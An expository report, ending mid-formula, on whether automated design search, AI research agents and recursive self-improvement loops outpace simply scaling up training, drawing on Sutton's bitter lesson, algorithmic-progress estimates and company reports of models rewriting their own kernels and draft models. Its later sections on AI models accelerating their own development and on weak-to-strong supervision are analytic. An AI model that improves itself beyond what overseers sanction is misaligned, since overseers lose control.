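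The comparisons also test search methods only against each other, not against spending the whole budget on a larger training run. In the example with the small language model, the $14,400 spent on the search could instead pay for one run with 800 times the compute, which would lower the reducible loss by about 63% under the scaling law in the second section. The search could make up for that forgone improvement only through savings in later runs, so a fair test would need to apply the edited code to much larger models and compare it with code that engineers had tuned using the same compute.

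## Which designs lasted as compute grew

The bitter lesson is a claim about decades of research, whereas a controlled test lasts weeks or months. The historical record covers decades and shows which designs people kept as compute grew. It is messier evidence, though, because nobody can rerun the history of computer chess under different conditions.

### Sutton's four cases

Sutton bases his argument on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers scaled something up and threw out some human knowledge, but they also kept some human design:

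| Field | What researchers scaled | What they dropped | What human design stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Search through about 200 million positions a second, on custom chips | Attempts to play the way people do | About 8,000 features for judging a position |
| Go, some 20 years later | Search, and learning by self-play | Go knowledge meant to make search unnecessary | The rules, the search procedure and the network's layout |
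| Speech, from the 1970s | Statistical models, then deep networks with huge training sets | Rules about words, phonemes and the vocal tract | The hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, and later the network's layout |
| Vision | Deep networks | Edge detectors, geometric shapes and hand-made image features | Convolution and a few invariances |

Chess is the least clear-cut case. Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, combined massive search with a great deal of expert knowledge. One of its rules gave a rook about half the value of being on an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. That rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Many other features came from experts who had studied the games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost. In effect, people ran an outer loop by hand, playing games,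 studying the losses, rewriting the evaluation and playing again.

DeepMind's AlphaZero later taught itself chess, Go and shogi with none of those hand-made features. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this. If he is right, the features were worth having on 1997 hardware and became unnecessary within about two decades, which is roughly what Sutton claims.

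The parts researchers kept are also more general than the ones they dropped. Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so it relies only on an object looking much the same wherever it appears, while hand-made edge detectors rely on a theory of how vision works.

People designed all of the winning methods. Chess and Go programs search over moves, not over designs for the program, and researchers invented hidden Markov models and convolution themselves. The four cases are good evidence for scaling up simple methods, but they are no evidence that an automated outer loop finds better methods.

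### Brooks's and Nielsen's objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to *The Bitter Lesson* within about a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that scaling up moves human work elsewhere rather than eliminating it. People build convolution into image networks because learning it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. They also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and use their knowledge to label the training data.

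Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned how the color of a pixel relates to the color of an object. Brooks considers that collecting more labeled pictures to fix this would build in knowledge just as much as programming a color-correction stage would.

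He also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs and that Moore's law was slowing. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain. He would judge each solution by all the resources it requires, including human ingenuity.

The hardware objection has held up least well. Nielsen expected compute per dollar to improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, and many organizations to start paying millions of dollars for a training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. It grew despite slower progress on single chips because companies could buy more of them. Brooks was right, however, that this would put the largest experiments out of reach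 of university departments.

His point about human work is harder to answer. The best reply came from a commenter on his post, who thought both men were right. The commenter agreed with Sutton that large banks of learned filters had beaten hand-designed image features, but argued that researchers still gain from building knowledge into a network's structure. The difficulty, the commenter said, is finding constraints that rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. By that test, researchers were right to build in convolution but not a fixed list of edge types.

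Nielsen adds that the bitter lesson may depend on the field. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told him that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nielsen also notes that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, and that human insight has improved the factoring of large integers far more than Moore's law has. The operating-system example is less clear-cut now that language models write programs, although those programs are still ordinary code.

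### Language models and Sutton's own view

The economist Brad DeLong considers language models the bitter lesson's greatest success. He writes in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that they have proved it "much truer than Sutton would have dared imagine", at least for problems that resemble search and learning, and he asks how far that class of problems extends.

Sutton appears to disagree about language models. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him titled "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end" (RL is reinforcement learning, Sutton's field). The AI critic Gary Marcus said Sutton had "gotten off the bus".

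People who favor training bigger models can cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton himself probably never agreed with them. He ends the essay by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human text starts from exactly what people have discovered. By that standard, the large language model, their main example, is a hybrid that applies a general learning method at enormous scale to a store of human knowledge.

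### Clune's forecast and the compute objection

In 2019, Clune predicted that learned architectures, learning algorithms and training environments would replace hand-designed ones, as learned features had in vision. This forecast can be checked against the record.

The compute objection to the analogy is that learning an architecture requires a search over many runs, while a network learns its features during the same run that trains it. Cheaper compute helps both the outer loop and the single large run, so falling prices alone give no reason to expect the outer loop to win. If a budget grows a hundredfold, it can fund 100 candidates of the old size or one run with 100 times the compute. Under the DeepMind scaling law used for the break-even estimates, the large run roughly halves the reducible loss.

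Clune's comparison with deep learning in 2010 shows that a demanding method can become affordable, but not whether it becomes the best use of the money. He expected hand-designed systems to lead at first, so the fact that they still lead after seven years doesn't refute him.

### A scorecard from published recipes

Several recent sources describe what goes into a current language model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, followed open model recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. In between, developers adopted better optimizers and learning-rate schedules, cleaner initial weights and several new parts:

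- RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors.
- RMSNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, and QK-norm, which does something similar to queries and keys.
- SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward layer.

Gundlach and colleagues based their "Modern Transformer" partly on a 2025 Stanford course, and it has the same core: RoPE, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and the AdamW optimizer. DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

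Of these parts, SwiGLU has the clearest link to automated search. It computes

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}(xW) \odot (xV), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies the two results number by number, so that one half acts as a gate on the other. Google researchers found Swish in 2017 with an automated search over activation functions. Others had already proposed the same function by hand, however, and the gate is a human design. Search can therefore claim a share in half of one component.

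Nvidia has made more use of architecture search than most developers. Its Nemotron-H models (2025) use squared ReLU, an activation function found by the Primer search, and it produced its larger Llama-Nemotron models (2025) by running an architecture search on trained Llama models to make them run faster.

| Design | Where it came from | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, mixture of experts, RoPE, RMSNorm | People | Standard or common parts |
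| AdamW | People | Still a usual default |
| Muon | People, through speedruns | In production at several companies |
| Swish | Automated search, and separately people | Inside SwiGLU |
| Squared ReLU | Automated search (Primer) | In some models |
| Evolved Transformer | Automated search | Used in the chatbot Meena in 2020, absent from the recipes above |
| Lion | Automated search | Absent from the recipes above |
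| VeLO | Meta-training | Failed beyond about 600 million parameters |
| DiscoRL's rules | Meta-training | Tested in games and simulated worlds |
| Learning rates, balance of model size and data | Many small training runs | In every serious recipe |
| Filters for training data | Classifiers trained to pick useful text | Common in recent data sets |

Among complete designs, hand-made ones have almost always won. So far, Clune's forecast seems to have come true only for small parts of designs. Training environments are not yet an exception, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that AI companies spend billions on data and environments.

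In the last two rows of the table, by contrast, the outer loops adjust settings and data, while people still design the structure. OLMo-2 presents a ladder of small models that determines the best settings for each size. UltraFineWeb, a 2025 data set, uses a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance. Nobody calls these outer loops architecture search or meta-learning.

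### Who is missing from the scorecard

The companies with the strongest models mostly do not disclose how they build them, so the scorecard covers open models and leaves out any searched architectures in closed ones.

Thousands of researchers have tried changes to the Transformer by hand, and they rarely publish the ones that had no effect. Far fewer groups have run a large automated search. Hand-made designs might lead simply because people have tried many more of them.

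Adoption also reflects convenience. Software libraries and chips are built around the standard Transformer and AdamW. An engineer can change an activation function in one line of code, whereas a learned optimizer comes with its own network, memory needs and bugs. This may partly explain why designs found by search remain in use mainly as small parts.

Sutton chose his examples of the bitter lesson after their outcomes were known, so the list is subject to selection bias. Nielsen suspects that the lesson is also nearly circular, because if "AI" means the problems on which hand-written methods struggled, the lesson is bound to hold for AI.

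### How much came from algorithms and how much from scale

A scorecard counts designs without saying how much each was worth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the scaling law, which predicts loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and let both count for more each year:

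$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which algorithms improve their use of parameters and data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A later model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more data than it was. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so effective compute grows at the rate $a + b$.

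"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 3 times a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the gain is about 22,000 times, while the physical compute used for training grew about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much scaling and algorithms each contributed to better predictions. This method adds the causes in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share was about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Scaling's large and growing share supports the train-bigger reading.

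The exact figures are doubtful for several reasons. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000. Compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and improvements in data are counted as improvements in algorithms. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, now concedes in his post for Epoch AI that one published criticism could mean the growth rate is up to nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His current guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

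Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and model design by experiment. They trained the model recipes on data sets from different years, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This gives Brooks some support, since much of the human ingenuity had gone into the data.

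Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures suggest some overlap. Independent gains would multiply to about 44, but the joint gain they report is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over six years. On that measure, adding the new model recipe to the new data increased the gain by only about 25%. They also warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have room for more mediocre text.

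### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so improvements overlap here as well. Adding generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76, which is only about 1.5 times a year over eleven years.

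Their explanation for the missing gains is that some improvements are worth more at larger scales. To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the rest:

| Model | Reducible loss falls as compute to the power of |
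|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | −0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | −0.093 |

If a Transformer trains with compute $C$, an LSTM of equal quality needs compute in proportion to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from a factor of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5.

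The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as equally useful at every scale. That is a reasonable approximation, but over the six orders of magnitude between these experiments and a 2023 training run, the small difference in exponents would nearly double the gain.

The other improvement that grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change by assuming that the Chinchilla law is correct.

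At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, extrapolation gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else. These multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add up, the first two account for 88% of the total. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*) give that paper's estimates as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. The higher figure would suit larger models, since GPT-3 had already used 24 times as much compute as the "2023" model in 2020.

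The extrapolation is bold, so the factor of 352 is uncertain, though the direction of the result seems fairly safe. The experiments ran for three days on eight graphics processors, and if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs. Better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper, just as it erased much of the lead that new optimizers once had over AdamW.

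The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. When each model in a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. Much of what looks like progress from new algorithms may therefore come from training an existing algorithm with more compute.

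### What this means for cheap search

The Chinchilla rule shows how an outer loop with small inner runs can miss a large improvement. Putting different budgets into the formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ | about 18× |

A search of 1,000 candidates at 10¹⁹ FLOP each would have used 10²² FLOP, a little less than one full run of the 2023 size, and found nothing worth keeping. At 10²¹ FLOP each, where the gain is easy to see, the same search would have used as much compute as 77 full runs. DeepMind's researchers found the rule with less compute because they suspected that the balance between model size and data mattered and fitted curves to runs of many sizes, rather than testing the rule as one candidate among a thousand.

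The Transformer would probably have been selected in a small search, since it was already well ahead in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, but the results would have badly understated its advantage at larger scale. Even its selection is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs and convolutional networks were more efficient than Transformers at small scale. Small runs overstate the benefit of Muon, whose advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew.

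Search with small training runs should work best for changes that help equally at every scale. Most components added to the Transformer since 2017 seem to be like this, but each usually improves compute efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Some of the larger gains may come from designs that look no better, or even worse, in small runs. An outer loop could look for these designs by comparing how quickly candidates improve with scale, instead of their scores at a single scale, but this would take several runs per candidate.

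Loss may also be the wrong measure of a design. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. Bigger networks and longer runs tend to fail because gradients explode or memory runs out, and much of the research on models went into preventing this. Gundlach and colleagues also note that RMSNorm saves little compute but makes training more stable. These failures are rare when an outer loop trains small networks for a short time, so the loop's results give no basis for keeping a part that prevents them.

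## What AI companies spend on experiments and gain from automated search

Before an AI company trains a model for release, its researchers run experiments at several sizes and keep the changes that help. This is an outer loop in which people propose and select the changes, and it costs more than the final training runs.

### Final runs as a share of the spending

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. The spending beyond those runs went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

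| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D total per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, reported their own spending totals when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. With three years, the total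 would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%.

The companies did not disclose the cost of the final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it. For most models, the estimate starts from training compute:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips, 15–35% utilization in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, a pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They sampled 50,000 random combinations of values to see how much such uncertainty affects the result. They also matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because a company pays for the compute months before the release.

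For GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of FLOP. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. It estimated that the run cost between about $130 million, with every input at its low end, and $1.2 billion, with every input at its high end.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4–23.5%), which is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute providers and leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower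 range makes final runs more expensive and raises their share.

None of this changes the main finding, because OpenAI's final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to make up half the spending. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

A dollar of experiments can buy less arithmetic than a dollar of final training, because chips sit idle while experiments fail, wait for each other or need debugging, whereas engineers work hard to keep the chips busy during a final run. If a dollar of experiments buys half as much, final runs account for about 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai, which is still a minority at all three.

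### What the shares reveal about copying

A company behind the frontier can read papers, hear rumours, train on the outputs of better models or learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, because the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's.

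The shares are almost no evidence either way, because there are only three companies and MiniMax's lead depends on a video model. They may also be the wrong measure, since a follower that skips most of the experiments and also trains a much smaller model would have the same ratio as the leader. Its total budget would be smaller, however, and MiniMax and Z.ai each spent 3–4% of what OpenAI did. Copying can explain only part of that difference, because their models were not as good as OpenAI's.

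### A multiplier of 4 to 10

Total R&D compute spending was 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs. The Evolved Transformer search used over 3,000 times the compute of one full inner run, and the hand-run project that Strubell and colleagues examined used 2,000 times the compute of its final model. Nobody can afford to spend thousands of times the cost of a final run when that run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most experiments have to be small. If each experiment cost 1% as much as an average final run, OpenAI's other R&D spending would cover about 940 experiments per final run.

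A search multiplier, strictly defined, compares all the attempts to find one design with one training run of that design. This figure doesn't fit that definition. The R&D total includes synthetic data, which is used in the final run rather than to choose its design, and basic research that may help a model three years later or may never help one. It also combines spending on several released models and is measured in dollars rather than compute.

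For each dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent $9.40 on everything else. Suppose all of that $9.40 went to search. To recover it on the same year's models, the search would have to cut the compute they need by a factor of 10.4. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3 times a year, which saves $2 for each dollar of final runs, or about a fifth of the $9.40. But later models use the same discoveries. If the next year's final runs are four times as large, a threefold gain saves another $8. That brings the total to $10, so the research roughly pays for itself by the second year.

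This calculation overstates the company's return on research because much of the threefold gain came from other people's published work. But it also leaves out a benefit, since some research produces abilities that no amount of training with older methods would. Secrecy matters to these companies because a rival that copies the result gets the $10 without paying the $9.40.

### What past innovations used

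Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much compute individual discoveries had taken, in order to judge whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, for each, added up the training compute of the models in the original paper. Some of the entries are parts of the standard recipe:

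| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Half of the 36 used less than 10²¹ FLOP. Nine of those used a negligible amount, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so confirming that they work doesn't require a full training run. Some of these instead need a lot of hardware for a short time; for example, testing one method of splitting a model across machines took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Barnett calculates that a cap at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the catalogue.

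The compute budgets for all 36 innovations add up to only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget for Llama 3. The Primer search used over 50 times as much compute as the experiments in the Transformer paper.

Barnett's list contains only successes, which partly explains why its experiments are small while companies spend several times the cost of their final runs on R&D. Papers rarely report the failed attempts and preliminary tests behind an idea, and proof that it works at scale often comes later, from other people's runs. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, though not on what they needed, since they could have used less. If one idea in 100 succeeded, and failures took as much compute as successes, finding these 36 ideas would have taken about as much compute as four Llama 3 runs. The success rate is made up, but the example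 shows how a list of small experiments can be consistent with large R&D spending.

The small budgets are also mostly from earlier years. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. All eight entries from 2024 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10²². However, five of the eight are DeepSeek's own work, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite themselves, so the recent part of the trend may reflect one company's habits as much as the field's.

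One explanation for the growth is that researchers use whatever compute they have. Barnett found that experiments used more FLOP where more hardware was available, and he expects people under a tight cap to run smaller tests and stop them earlier. The other is that the remaining discoveries require larger experiments. The Chinchilla rule was barely detectable at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and establishing it took 10²³ FLOP of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that applying the rule to one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would save several times the compute used in those experiments. If the trend lasts until 2028, the median innovation whose compute can be measured will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10 to 100 times less than frontier training runs used in 2025.

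The compute used per candidate in the catalogue is encouraging for automated search, but the number of candidates may be a problem. People found these 36 by choosing what to test, and an outer loop that chose badly would need many more experiments of the same size.

### Savings from automated loops in production

Several companies report savings from loops in which a language model proposes the changes. These savings are all self-reported, and the companies mostly leave out what the search cost.

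AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so $s$ in the break-even rule is 1%, and the search breaks even once training spending reaches 100 times the search cost. Suppose the search tried 100,000 programs, the limit for Google Cloud's customers, at $1 each for proposing and timing. This price is deliberately high, since the kernel example in the section on program search came to under three cents per candidate. The search would then cost $100,000 and break even after $10 million of training. GPT-4.5's final run cost 13 times that even on the lowest assumptions, and a Gemini run is presumably of a similar order. Engineers' time to write the evaluator and check the kernel would add to the cost, but Novikov and colleagues say the system replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

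The search was therefore almost certainly worth doing, though the gain was small. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at a threefold improvement a year, produces a 1% gain in a little over three days.

AlphaEvolve saved more compute outside training. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that, according to Novikov and colleagues, had recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute for over a year. If Gemini training took a tenth of Google's compute, the kernel would have saved a seventh as much as this rule. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU and sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, by up to 32.5%.

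Meta reports larger speedups for single kernels. Its system, described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), made kernels in production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. But the saving for a whole model can be much smaller, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Cunningham and colleagues also note that hardware limits how much kernels can improve. Code already running at 50% of the hardware's limit can at most double in speed, whereas some other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude.

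The biggest claimed savings are in serving users. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote production kernels, and that this and other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%. A 20% cut to OpenAI's reported 2024 inference bill of $1.8 billion would save $360 million a year.

Sol also worked on its own draft model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so a good guess saves several slow steps. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features, and supervised its training. OpenAI reports that token generation became over 15% more efficient. This is a nested loop with training inside it, and heavy use of the product lets such a search recover its cost quickly. If Sol ran 500 experiments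 at $10,000 each, the search cost $5 million. A 15% gain in efficiency cuts the cost per token by 13%, so the search would break even after $38 million of token generation, about eight days of the 2024 bill.

These gains make a given model cheaper to run but not more capable. They can speed up AI progress indirectly if the company uses the freed chips for research.

### A 52-fold speedup on a benchmark

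Anthropic runs the same small test of automated research on each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

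This is strong evidence that models have become much better at the task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. If the arithmetic stays the same, a 52-fold speedup is possible only when the starting code uses less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Large training runs typically use 30–50%, so they could be sped up by a factor of 2 to 3.3 at most. A rewrite that also reduces the arithmetic could go further, but someone has to check that the model still learns as well, and at full scale that takes another large run.

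The test also fixes the goal in advance. Anthropic ran a more open-ended experiment in which agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Training on correct answers gives better performance than using the weak supervisor, and the score was the share of this gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours and using $18,000 of compute, recovered 97%. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which is a familiar problem when methods are scaled up.

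OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results from the company's own suite of research tasks. Sol scored 57.9% overall, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Its largest gain in percentage points, from 29.3% to 61.1%, was on a kernel-writing test, where a loop can check results in seconds. Terra, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family, beat Sol on two of the four published tests. It scored 14.5% to Sol's 9.7% on NanoGPT, apparently a test of training a small language model, and 51.5% to 50.3% on PostTrainBench Lite. OpenAI gives no error ranges for these scores, so either gap could be noise.

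### How much research compute now goes to AI assistants

According to the same July 2026 announcement, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference, or running models that write code for its own staff, grew 100-fold in six months. Token use by the company's agents grew about 22-fold. In the cost formula for program search, this is a rapid rise in spending on proposals, $p$, relative to spending on the experiments that evaluate them.

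The 100-fold figure is hard to interpret, though, without a starting level. A share can't exceed 100%, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would hardly have affected the compute left for experiments, while growth from 0.5% to 50% would have halved it. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on what companies spend on inference for research and found none. OpenAI says its adoption figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

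Anthropic's productivity figures also measure activity. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

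Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain in personal output is accurate, research would not go four times as fast. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, and people do the other half of the work four times as fast, the whole project goes 1.6 times as fast. To measure the effect on AI progress, a company would have to compare how quickly its models improve with and without AI assistance, using the same amount of experimental compute. None of these figures comes from such a comparison.

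## Economic models of when improvement loops would speed AI progress

An improvement loop can save many times the compute it uses without accelerating AI progress. The break-even rule only requires a search to save more compute than it uses. Progress accelerates only if each gain also brings the next one sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

Suppose a company's research doubles algorithmic efficiency in 12 months, so that a model of a given capability takes half as much compute to train. The research costs $1 billion and saves $5 billion, so the company should do it again. If the next doubling takes 14 months and the one after that 16, each can still be worth several times its cost, but progress is slowing. Progress would be accelerating if the three doublings took, for example, 12, 10 and 8 months.

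A one-time speedup in research does not make progress keep accelerating. If AI assistants make all research 1.6 times as fast, a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes 7.5. Later doublings will then take longer again as ideas get harder to find, unless the assistants keep improving and speed up research further.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if better AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Recent AI progress doesn't show whether this is happening, because staff numbers and chip supplies have been doubling or tripling every year. A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration that comes from better software alone, on roughly constant hardware.

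### Research output from people and compute

Most models of this process adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI research as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research labour and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, four times the research effort only doubles the rate of discovery.

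The function $F$ combines compute and labour into research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs uses $\sigma$% more compute per researcher.

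At $\sigma = 0.5$ with equal weights, the formula simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

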